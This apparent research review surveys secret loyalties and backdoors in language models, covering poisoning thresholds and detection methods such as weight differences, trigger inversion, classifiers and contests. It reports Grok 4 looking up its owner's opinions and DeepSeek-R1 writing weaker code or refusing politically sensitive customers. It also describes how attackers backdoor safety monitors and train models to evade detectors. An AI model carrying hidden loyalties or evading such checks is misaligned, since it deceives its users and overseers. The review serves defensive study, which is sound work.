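Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 random conversations from each training set and asked it to rate how concerning each one was. Among the conversations with the highest rating, 5 of 7 were poisoned in the 12.5 per cent set, 3 of 5 in the 6.25 per cent set, and 1 of 3 in the 3.125 per cent set.

They call this a primary line of defence, but the numbers are small. The three samples would have held about 22 poisoned conversations, and the monitor gave 9 of them the top rating, or about 40 per cent. It also gave that rating to about 2 per cent of the harmless conversations. If $s$ is the poisoned share, the share of flagged conversations that are really poisoned is

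$$
\frac{0.4\,s}{0.4\,s + 0.02\,(1-s)}
$$

If one conversation in 10,000 is poisoned, about 0.2 per cent of the flagged conversations are poisoned, so a reviewer would have to read about 500 of them to find each one. This is tedious but possible for a small fine-tuning set. The poisoned examples were also unusually easy to spot, because many encouraged political violence.

### How much data a loyalty needs

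Some people expect a secret loyalty to take more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor that produces gibberish. They argue that the model has to learn to pursue somebody's interests in situations the training never covered, which is harder than linking a phrase to a response. If a loyalty did take many more examples than an ordinary backdoor, data filters would be more useful against it.

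Others reply that a capable model already knows most of this. If prompted to act as a secret supporter of a well-known government, it can work out what that government wants and how a discreet supporter would behave. Training would only need to attach this knowledge to some cue. The first camp accepts that the model has this knowledge, but doubts that a few examples can turn it into a lasting disposition that the model acts on without being told.

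Lamerton and Roger provide the only direct comparison. They gave the 7B model a fixed-trigger backdoor for the same politician, and it worked every time after 896 examples. The loyalty took about 60,000 examples and still worked only 70 per cent of the time. This suggests that the loyalty needs about 67 times as many examples, but early in training the fixed backdoor often fired without its trigger. The false trigger rate peaked at 21 per cent and had fallen to 1 per cent by 16,000 examples. For an attacker who needs the backdoor to stay hidden, the loyalty could take closer to four times as many examples.

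The tests with smaller poisoned shares do not settle the question either. Lamerton and Roger lowered the share by adding harmless data, while keeping the model's exposure to poisoned examples about the same. The loyalty persisted, but nobody has measured how few poisoned examples are enough to instill it, or whether larger models need fewer.

### The case that the threat can be addressed

Kwon and colleagues say the threat can be addressed, mainly because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. An examiner can test for loyalty to a named person, whereas a model whose goals go wrong by accident could end up with almost any goal. Kwon and colleagues want researchers to build more test models, try existing defences on them, find out which attacks are feasible, protect monitoring systems, and develop ways to detect and remove a loyalty after training.

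*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that someone has to plant a secret loyalty. If investigators trace it to an employee, the company can dismiss that person and retrain the model. An attacker who got AI agents to do the tampering would have to give them instructions, which might show up in chat logs. One attacker is also unlikely to compromise every developer at once, so models from different companies could check each other's work. According to the essay, this last defence is likely to weaken because one company will probably pull far ahead of the rest.

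All of this assumes the monitors are reliable. Bowers and colleagues (2026) used 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, and its normal performance changed so little that red-teaming could miss the backdoor. An attacker inside a developer might therefore tamper with both the model and the system that monitors it.

It is also too early to rank fixed triggers as the lesser danger in practice. Researchers have already built coding agents with harmful fixed triggers that work, but nobody has published a model that has a broad loyalty and chooses its own opportunities to act on it. The argument for giving secret loyalties priority is mostly about what more capable models could do.

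### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Kwon and colleagues also cite Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that is already in public use. In July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt by asking whom the model supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and requesting a one-word answer. The model's visible reasoning showed that it searched for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel".

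The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion and US immigration. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* describes one case in which the reasoning included a statement that alignment with Musk's view "is considered".

The behaviour was real but inconsistent. Willison found two other examples of it, but also a case in which Grok 4 looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When he asked whom "one" should support, he got a long answer with a table of arguments. Kwon and colleagues describe the model as consulting Musk's views systematically before some answers, a stronger claim than Willison's "sometimes". Nobody counted how often the search occurred over a large set of questions.

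There is little evidence that anybody intended Grok 4 to look to Musk for its opinions. The model readily repeated its system prompt, which did not mention Musk and told it to seek sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that Grok 4 could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so looked to him when a user asked for its opinion. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. The company had an interest in calling the behaviour an accident, but Willison, an outsider, had suggested this explanation first.

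xAI responded by adding an instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, as Willison (2025) recorded. This changed the prompt and not the weights, so the underlying tendency may have remained in the model.

Whether the case counts as a secret loyalty depends on the definition. The position paper's abstract requires only that a model advance someone's interests without disclosure. Forethought's summary adds that somebody must have caused this intentionally, which nobody has shown for Grok 4. The behavior was not very well hidden either, since users found the searches by reading the model's reasoning.

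### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

The other prominent case concerns code from DeepSeek-R1, an open model by a Chinese company. In September 2025, the US security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek produced more flawed code for groups the Chinese government opposes. In one example from Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, a system written for the Islamic State militant group had nearly twice as many flaws. This is weak evidence of loyalty to Beijing, because a model from any country might be reluctant to help a terrorist group.

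*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) describes how CrowdStrike ran the full model of 671 billion weights directly, without DeepSeek's app or its filters. The team used 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt, which described the customer in different ways, such as a financial institution in Taiwan. They ran each combination five times, producing 30,250 responses. Another language model rated the security of the code. In a sample of 85 responses, it agreed with a human reviewer 91 per cent of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

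With no description of the customer, 19 per cent of the code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, though these figures give 43 per cent. It also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-west China.

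Each version of the prompt produced only 250 responses. If the 19 per cent also comes from 250 responses, the gap of 8.2 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.7 points, and chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 3 per cent of comparisons. With 120 comparisons, three or four such gaps would be unsurprising. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most striking results, because the company gives a precise rate for this scenario but not for Taiwan or Hong Kong. A full list of rates would show whether the highest rates are mostly for sensitive topics.

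An attempt to repeat the finding failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes testing two of the prominent triggers with four approaches, including one that used conventional software to check the code for flaws. None showed a noticeable difference from the control. The closest replication had 100 responses per condition and could easily have missed an effect of the size CrowdStrike found. About 85 per cent of the code was also vulnerable without a trigger, which left little room for it to get worse. gersonkroiz notes that CrowdStrike had left out details of its method and that the replication team had no security background.

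CrowdStrike found a much larger effect on refusals. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. DeepSeek-R1 often planned the task in detail in its reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. Because the team ran the model without outside filters, the refusals must have come from the weights. But gersonkroiz found that on realistic software problems the model kept working for a company that promoted Falun Gong and refused only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

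CrowdStrike does not claim to know why the code got worse, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the company may have trained the model to avoid certain subjects. The model could then have learned to associate those subjects with something bad, which could have affected the code it wrote. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow subject leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. On that explanation, the refusals could result from a deliberate policy, while the security flaws were accidental.

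## What comparing or reading the weights reveals

By late 2026 several researchers had directly tested whether a planted behaviour leaves traces in the weights of an ordinary language model, which the theorems about undetectable backdoors don't settle. Most of the methods that worked compared the suspect model with a related model without the planted behaviour.

### What a weight difference is

A language model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. If somebody made the suspect model by fine-tuning a base model that the examiner trusts, the two models have matrices of the same shape, and the examiner can subtract one from the other:

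$$
\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}
$$

The result is the weight difference, which records exactly what the fine-tuning changed. A single matrix in a model with seven billion weights can have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so its difference contains about 16.8 million numbers. Researchers summarise them with a singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into a sum of simple parts:

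$$
\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0
$$

Each part has an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$. When the activity entering the matrix points along $v_i$, the fine-tuned model adds activity along $u_i$. In the cookery assistant that rhymes, one part might respond to "marigold" and push the model towards verse.

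A few parts are often enough to describe the change. Low-rank adapters, a popular way to fine-tune with fewer resources, limit the number of parts by design. The developer leaves the original matrix alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the change, $\Delta W = BA$. If the thin matrices are eight numbers wide, they hold 65,536 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix, and $\Delta W$ has at most eight parts.

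Full fine-tuning can change every weight independently, but the changes still tend to concentrate in a few directions. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain why in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. At each token of the training data, training adds a small product of two vectors to a weight matrix, one for the incoming activity and one for the correction the model needed. If 250 such products all link the same trigger to the same response, they point the same way and add up to 250 times the size of one. If they were the same size but pointed in unrelated directions, they would add up to only about $\sqrt{250} \approx 16$ times the size of one. Real training departs from these figures because the corrections shrink as the model learns and ordinary examples also have much in common.

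The concentration is only partial in practice. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights*, measured it in one matrix per layer of three small, fully fine-tuned models. The 16 strongest directions, out of at most 640, typically held 15 to 19 per cent of the change, measured by squared size. That is six or seven times what they would hold if the change were spread evenly across all directions.

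A planted change therefore doesn't have to be among the largest, and ordinary fine-tuning can also produce large changes. Khilar took two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model and scored every token by how strongly each one's weight difference acted on it. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78, because any fine-tuning of that base tends to amplify the same directions. An examiner needs to know what changes fine-tuning normally produces in order to recognise an abnormal one.

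### Naming the trigger without running the suspect

Khilar built a trigger recovery method on this comparison, and it never runs the suspect model. The examiner first runs the trusted base model to record the activity $x_\ell(k)$ that each token $k$ produces on entering layer $\ell$. The method then multiplies this activity by the weight difference of each matrix $M$ that receives it, and averages the sizes of the results:

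$$
s_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_\ell|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\ell} \left\lVert \Delta W^{M}_\ell\, x_\ell(k) \right\rVert
$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_\ell$ is the set of those matrices. The examiner does the same for a handful of clean fine-tunes and uses their mean $\mu_\ell(k)$ and standard deviation $d_\ell(k)$ to correct the score:

$$
z_\ell(k) = \frac{s_\ell(k) - \mu_\ell(k)}{d_\ell(k)}
$$

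Suppose "the" scores 9.1 in the suspect model and averages 9.0 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its corrected score is the difference divided by the standard deviation, or 0.2. If "marigold" scores only 4.0 in the suspect model but averages 3.0 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its corrected score is 5. The method takes each token's highest corrected score across several early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the token with the highest remaining score.

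When a prompt began with a short trigger phrase, the test backdoors made the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The training data also contained similar phrases that had no effect, so noticing an unusual opening was not enough to identify the trigger. The top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 models, which had about 360 million weights each. Luck can't explain that, because the vocabulary had some 50,000 tokens. But the 14 models used only six different phrases, and two of those had influenced Khilar's choice of which layers to read.

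The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. In one run, they flagged every backdoored model but also two of six clean ones, because the size of the weight changes depends on how fast the developer trains. After Khilar rescaled the changes to a standard size, none of the six clean models was above the threshold. With only six clean models tested, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 39 per cent. The method needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, which can be for a different task.

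An attacker who knows the method's formula can defeat the method. Khilar trained eight models to keep the trigger's score low while learning the backdoor. The method's top candidate was the wrong token in all eight, while the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt. The trigger still had the highest score in at least one of the places the method reads, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, along with more false leads. The method can also miss a backdoor in layers deeper than those it reads.

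An examiner who finds the trigger this way can't disable the backdoor by resetting the weights that revealed it. When Khilar restored every weight the method reads to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

### Deciding whether anybody asked for the change

A weight difference contains every change, including those the customer paid for. Bulut gave a language model a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do and a one-page summary of the weight difference, then asked whether the fine-tuning had done anything else that affected security.

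For the experiment, Bulut made 1,520 fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google. In the main backdoor, a project name in the prompt triggered the model to write code that sent its web requests to a different address. A script produced the page, which had 80 rows. Half listed the tokens that best matched the strongest directions of change. The other half showed which tokens the altered last layer favoured at each point in the answers to six example tasks. The addresses in those tasks ended in "test". On a typical page from a backdoored model, one row showed that the fine-tuning favoured "invalid" at the end of an address, which none of 22 clean fine-tunes did.

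GPT-6 Astra, the language model that read the pages, flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2 per cent. When the brief permitted the new address, it flagged only one of the 47. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the new address, it flagged none, so its verdicts depended on that evidence. When poisoned examples made up only 4 per cent of the training data, it found a smaller share, 11 of 16.

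Most other planted changes were harder to find:

| Planted change | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor, a new ending for the address | 40 of 47 |
| A different new ending | 14 of 16 |
| A look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| An extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One changed character in the address | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful changes that another language model proposed | 2 of 16 |
| Main backdoor, planted with a low-rank adapter | 0 of 48 |

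Bulut designed the page while working with the main backdoor, so the lower rows are a better guide to an unexpected attack. The adapters failed because they changed only the attention parts of the network, which left the half of the page about the last layer empty.

The language model may also have added little to what the page already showed. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also found 40 of the 47, although it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Bulut could not show that the language model was better overall. In a small trial on a model with a billion weights, the method flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones.

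The examiner learned more from running the models than from comparing their weights. Bulut ran each suspect model and its base model on the six example tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens to which the suspect gave at least twice the base model's probability. From these lists, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoors had slightly changed the models' probabilities even on ordinary prompts, though not enough to change their answers.

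Both approaches need the base model, and the weight page also needed 52 clean fine-tunes across its two halves. Bulut's earlier pilot showed that a closely matched clean model helps a lot. A language model given the weights of one backdoored and one clean fine-tune identified the backdoored one in all 17 pairs, but it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models when it had to judge each model alone.

### Turning the change into words

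An attacker can weaken the comparison of outputs by training a backdoored model to match the base model more closely on ordinary prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether they could still detect such a model from its weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba with four billion weights, to make six backdoored models. The trigger was a fixed string in four of them and a topic, either classical music or a famous person, in the other two.

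They took the strongest output directions $u_i$ of the weight difference at each layer and turned them into words. A direction in the middle of the network doesn't correspond to any word directly, because later layers will still transform it. They therefore used a "lens", a matrix $J_\ell$ that estimates how a small push at layer $\ell$ would change the activity at the end of the network:

$$
\text{scores} = W_U\, \text{norm}\left(J_\ell\, u_i\right)
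$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns its final activity into a score for each token. The method combines the rankings from most layers into one list of 72,558 words and word pieces. For a model that worked whales into its answers, "whale" came first, so an examiner reading the list would probably notice it. The next entries were "the", "for" and some stray letters.

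The table shows the rank of the best word for each target behaviour. The middle column of figures is for a second version of each model, which Petrowitsch and colleagues trained to reveal less on prompts without the trigger. The clean controls were trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers.

| Target behaviour and trigger | Backdoored | Backdoored, less visible | Clean control |
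|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile sentence, string | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Mentioning whales, string | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentioning whales, classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Negative about a person, that person | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |
| Complying with harmful requests, string | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| The same, planted with a low-rank adapter | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A telling word was in the top ten in 11 of the 12 backdoored models. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the words to look for from what the backdoored models wrote, and their method doesn't decide whether a model is backdoored, so this result is not a detection rate and there is no false positive rate. The scoring is also generous for behaviours with several suitable words, since only the highest-ranked one counted.

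The controls show which rankings are evidence of planted behaviour. Whales ranked far down the list for a clean model, so finding them near the top points to the planted behaviour. For harmful requests, the words to look for were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". With the adapter, these ranked almost as high in the clean control, which had been trained to refuse. An examiner with only the base model for comparison could have told that the fine-tuning affected refusals, but not whether it had weakened or strengthened them.

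Petrowitsch and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for the trigger instead of the behaviour. For four of the six models, their method ranked a trigger word first or second. It did nearly the same for the clean controls, because they had also learned from prompts containing the trigger. A candidate found this way is worth testing in the running model, but it is evidence of a backdoor only if it changes the model's answers.

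Comparing weights and comparing outputs failed in different circumstances. A method that compared output probabilities ranked whales first for the ordinary string-triggered model, but 8,582nd for the less visible version. Comparing weights worked on both, but it depends on the order of the network's internal units. Someone can reorder these units without changing any of the network's answers, and subtracting one model's weights from the other's then mostly measures the reordering. This moved whales from first to 101st in the weight comparison but did not affect the output comparison. Using both methods would have exposed either trick, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a model that combined the two tricks.

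They assumed a clean base model, and at least a fifth of their training examples contained the trigger. In a large commercial fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the strongest directions might reflect only the legitimate training.

### Classifiers trained on weights

In an older approach, researchers train many clean and many backdoored models, compute the same measurements for each, and fit a classifier to tell the two groups apart. An examiner can then apply the classifier to a new model without knowing the trigger.

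The largest test of this idea was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how competing teams submitted detectors and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen. One team measured simple properties of each weight matrix $A$, such as its mean, its largest value and its stable rank:

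$$
\text{stable rank}(A) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}
$$

The stable rank is 1 if a single direction accounts for the whole matrix, and it rises as the strength spreads over more directions. A planted behaviour might shift numbers like this slightly, and a classifier can combine many such shifts.

The team's AUROC for telling backdoored models from clean ones depended heavily on the task. It was 0.95 for a language processing round and 0.99 for two of the three malware detection rounds, but 0.72 for the third and 0.75 for object detection in images. Reese and colleagues report that analysing weights worked best on small models, especially when clean ones were available for reference. A large network has many weights that contribute little to its main task, so a backdoor can be spread across them in changes too small to notice. In the later rounds, which used larger models, searching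 for the trigger was arguably more successful.

Classifiers must also handle the arbitrary order of a network's units, since two equivalent models can store the same numbers in different places. One solution is to sort each matrix's weights by size before comparing them. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which IARPA funded, describes a classifier that subtracts a reference model's weights and takes a weighted sum of the differences. Bulut notes that it did well on several benchmarks. A classifier this simple can succeed only if the planted changes are fairly consistent from model to model.

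In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to low-rank adapters, which people share on public hubs as small separate files. An adapter is already a weight difference, so the examiner doesn't need to subtract a base model. The team trained 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, then used the matrices of about 80 per cent of them to train a neural network to tell the two kinds apart. In tests on the rest, it classified between 98 and 100 per cent correctly. The triggers included rare words, whole sentences, sentence structures and a biblical style. The base models had up to 13 billion weights.

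A trained classifier can find information in the same kind of adapter file that Bulut used, so Bulut's failure with adapters was at least partly a failure of the one-page summary. But the classifier had an easier task in one respect, because its test adapters were made by the same process as its training adapters, with the same datasets and similar settings. A stranger's adapter might differ from both groups. Khilar cites another adapter detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

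Bulut also objects that the clean models in such studies do ordinary tasks. As far as Bulut knows, none has a harmless rule that changes the output as narrowly as a backdoor does. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise any narrow rule, and then flag a customer's legitimate instruction to use a new web address. In Bulut's own experiment, the language model flagged none of 16 models with harmless hidden rules. This is encouraging, but the true false-positive rate could still be up to about 20 per cent.

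### A change to fewer than ten neurons

All of these methods look for the effects of training, but an attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing the weights directly. Microsoft Research did this to AI agents in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) by changing fewer than ten neurons, and the altered models' benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals.

An examiner with the original file could find this kind of change in minutes. The weight difference would be zero almost everywhere, and the few exceptions would identify the changed neurons. If the attacker or a later user had also fine-tuned the model, small changes throughout the network would hide the original edit.

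Microsoft Research also built a detector that works without a reference model. It flagged 91.4 per cent of the altered test checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent of the clean ones. This is good evidence that a planted behaviour can be visible in a single set of weights. However, the evidence covers only one way of altering a model, and a behaviour learned from thousands of poisoned examples might not leave a few unusual neurons behind.

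Researchers have also tested whether general-purpose language models can find edited neurons without a reference. In a study Bulut cites, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect the weights and run the model. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 per cent of 114 altered checkpoints, which had between 8 and 31 billion weights, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 per cent. Of 103 unaltered public models, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. But GPT-6 Astra's false positive rate was low because it gave no verdict on the other 102 models, and it did not declare any of them clean.

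### When there is a reference to trust

Many recipients of a modified model have a trustworthy original to compare it with. A company that sends its own model to a contractor for fine-tuning can keep a copy and subtract its weights from those of the returned model. Someone who downloads an altered version of a popular open model, such as one that no longer refuses requests, can usually get the original from its developer and check the file's hash.

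The examiner may also have to make clean fine-tunes for comparison, and their cost depends on the model's size. Bulut trained and checked all 1,520 small models in 38.5 hours on one workstation, or about a minute and a half each. Even five clean fine-tunes of a model with hundreds of billions of weights would be expensive.

If the base model is itself poisoned, subtracting it hides the problem. Let $W_0$ be the weights that the base would have had without the poison, $P$ the planted change and $F$ the effect of later, harmless fine-tuning. The comparison gives

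$$
(W_0 + P + F) - (W_0 + P) = F
$$

A change planted during pretraining is in both the pretrained model and the version trained further from it, so it cancels out when the two are compared. For example, comparing one of the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining to its pretrained version would mainly show the effects of the later clean training.

A substitute reference for such a model is hard to find. Another developer's model won't work, because it started from different random numbers and its weights don't correspond one to one. An earlier checkpoint is useful only if the developer saved it before training on the poisoned documents, and even then the difference would include everything else the model had learned since. Training a classifier on thousands of clean and poisoned base models would take far more computation than training it on thousands of adapters.

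The remaining methods, such as the Microsoft Research detector and the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, need no reference model, but researchers have tested them only on behaviours added to finished models.

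## How far detectors can be trusted in practice

Researchers measure nearly all detection rates on models they built for the purpose. They usually plant the backdoors with standard settings and often test at least as many backdoored models as clean ones. In a model downloaded from a public hub, an attacker may have worked to hide the backdoor, which makes it easier to miss. Probably very few models on the hub contain a backdoor at all, so most alarms will be false.

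### How the planting affects detection

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested what happens when an attacker varies how intensely a model learns from the poisoned data. Benchmark builders tend to choose settings that produce a strong backdoor quickly, but an attacker cares more about staying hidden and may accept longer training or a slightly weaker backdoor.

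The team planted backdoors at three training intensities. Standard training followed the usual practice, gentle training used less poisoned data and changed the weights less, and heavy training changed the weights more and continued long after the backdoor worked. Most of the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or identified hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. In the main model, RoBERTa-Base, the backdoors worked on average on 74 to 100 per cent of triggered inputs, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's.

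Yan and colleagues tested three detectors on 140 models from the TrojAI programme, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO and DBS use trigger inversion, and the third is a classifier trained on simple statistics of each layer's weights. The detectors caught between 69 and 81 per cent of the backdoored models. DBS wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the clean models, PICCOLO 4 per cent and the weight classifier none.

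Two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors gave 18 comparisons on RoBERTa-Base. Gentle training and heavy training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them. The table shows the share of backdoored Electra-Base, RoBERTa-Large and Llama models that the detectors caught. The trigger was a rare word in the Llama models and a sentence in the others.

| Model and detector | Standard training | Gentle training | Heavy training |
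|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base, DBS | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Electra-Base, PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Electra-Base, weight classifier | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Large, DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% |
| RoBERTa-Large, PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-Large, weight classifier | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, weight classifier | 77% | 17% | 7% |

Gentle and heavy training defeat trigger inversion in different ways. The search tries to lower a loss, which measures how far a candidate string is from reliably producing the attacker's label. In one case Yan and colleagues examined, the real trigger had a loss of about 0.6 after standard training but about 5.0 after gentle training, so a search that reached the trigger might not have identified it. After heavy training, only the exact trigger worked, and strings near it provided almost no information about where to search next.

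The weight classifier failed on heavily trained models because their weights had moved far from those of every model in its training set, clean or backdoored. Yan and colleagues suggest adding heavily trained models to that set and choosing detection thresholds from a wider range of backdoors, but they tested neither change. The backdoors they studied only caused wrong labels, and their largest model had about a billion weights, so the figures don't apply directly to scanners for large chat models.

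Trigger inversion has had uneven results on newer models too. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several methods on Qwen3 and Flan-T5 models with up to four billion weights. The older methods recovered a one-token trigger well only for some combinations of dataset, model and amount of poison. The paper's new method did much better, especially on a three-token phrase. Researchers have also designed planting methods to evade detection, with mixed success.

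### What defence papers usually test

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. More than 73 per cent of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images that are easy to classify. Only about 20 per cent of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a harder collection of photographs. Researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it and adapted. They also reported too little about how defences behave when there is no attack, which a buyer needs to know to estimate false positives.

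Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on image classifiers, using five kinds of attack. The defences' performance varied substantially with the dataset, model and attack, and some did much worse than in their published results. The experiments didn't test language models, but they show how easily researchers can overestimate a defence, even in a field that is older and better developed than the study of language model backdoors.

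Published results for detectors that need no clean data can differ widely. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) presents HTell, which feeds random numbers into the last part of a classifier and checks whether the answers concentrate on one label. It caught 99.03 per cent of more than 6,000 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11 per cent of over 700 clean ones. A scan took about 13 milliseconds.

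*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), a much larger study from the German research centre CISPA, covers more than 30,000 models and finds that existing detectors of this type fail on most pre-trained models. The researchers built a better detector based on how quickly an optimisation process settles (its convergence speed), but they say that some problems remain unsolved. The study's summary refers to deep learning models in general and does not mention language models, so it is only indirect evidence about scanners for chat models. Still, it suggests that HTell could perform much worse on models from another source.

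### Public contests

In a contest, the people looking for a backdoor did not plant it, so they can't tune their methods to it as easily. The rules still affect how much a success means, and early contests usually gave entrants a large part of the answer. In the large-model track of CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023*, for example, entrants received the outputs and looked for prompts that produced them.

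In the contest described in *Competition Report* (2024), entrants looked for a single string that would get a model to answer any harmful request. The organisers had heavily poisoned five Llama 2 models to make the backdoors strong. Experiments by Yan and colleagues show that results on backdoors planted at one intensity may not carry over to others.

Another contest, at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, asked entrants to recover triggers for specific harmful outputs. The Chinese laboratory VIPL says its winning team combined gradient-guided search, jailbreaks and membership inference, which estimates whether a model saw a text in training. The team led the runner-up by 12.1 per cent on the main score, a "reverse-engineering attack success rate". If a score depends on how often a string produces the harmful output, a jailbreak can earn points without being the planted trigger. In *ToxScreen*,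 gradient searches found jailbreaks but never the trigger.

Entrants in the 2026 Anti-BAD Challenge worked under conditions closer to those of someone who downloads a model. They had no training data, no information about the backdoor and no clean reference model, according to the challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*. But their task was to weaken the backdoors, which doesn't require finding the triggers.

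In the Jane Street contest, entrants did have to find triggers without knowing the target behaviour. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* gives one entrant's account of how comparing weights helped. The entrant worked out which public model Jane Street had altered to make the small practice model, then exaggerated the alteration:

$$
W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}})
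$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the altered one. At about $\alpha = 5$, the model began to recite the planted answer, a famous mathematical constant spelled out in words, without being given the trigger. At $\alpha = 10$ it produced gibberish. Because the answer was mathematical, the entrant tried prompts about mathematics, and many of them set off the backdoor. tushard reports that Jane Street later described this trigger as broader than intended, so the entrant had found prompts that set off the backdoor without finding the exact trigger string.

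Running the exaggerated version of a model with 671 billion weights would have cost too much, so for the three large models the entrant instead looked for tokens that matched the strongest directions of the weight difference. In one model, these included characters used to draw grids, and another language model guessed from them that the backdoor simulated the Game of Life, a mathematical system of cells that live or die. With the same method, the entrant found only quirks in the other two. A method's success on one backdoor was therefore a poor guide to its success on another, even though Jane Street had made all three models from the same base model.

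Some entrants were also confident in wrong answers. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* reports that an automated system for proposing and testing triggers solved the large models, but according to Jane Street, nobody fully identified the backdoors in two of them. Jane Street's list of false positives included unexpected German text and odd reactions to being greeted as Claude.

### The seven-model challenge of 2026

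In July 2026, the security company Vulcora released seven small models and offered a prize for finding a hidden trigger in one of them. The prize doubled every day until 20 July, when it reached 51,200 dollars. Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* explains that all seven came from the same public model with 135 million weights. One was a teaching model whose trigger Vulcora published, five were decoys, and one contained the secret backdoor.

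Entrants had to recover the exact trigger sentence. Vulcora's description of one of the models, *protora-mbd-challenge-3*, warned that near misses would not work. Entrants therefore lacked the advantage that inexact triggers had given the Microsoft scanner. Before the contest, Vulcora published a hash of the answer so that it could not change the answer later, and promised to reveal the answer on 21 July. Anyone who found the trigger could prove it by running the model. It is unclear whether anyone did.

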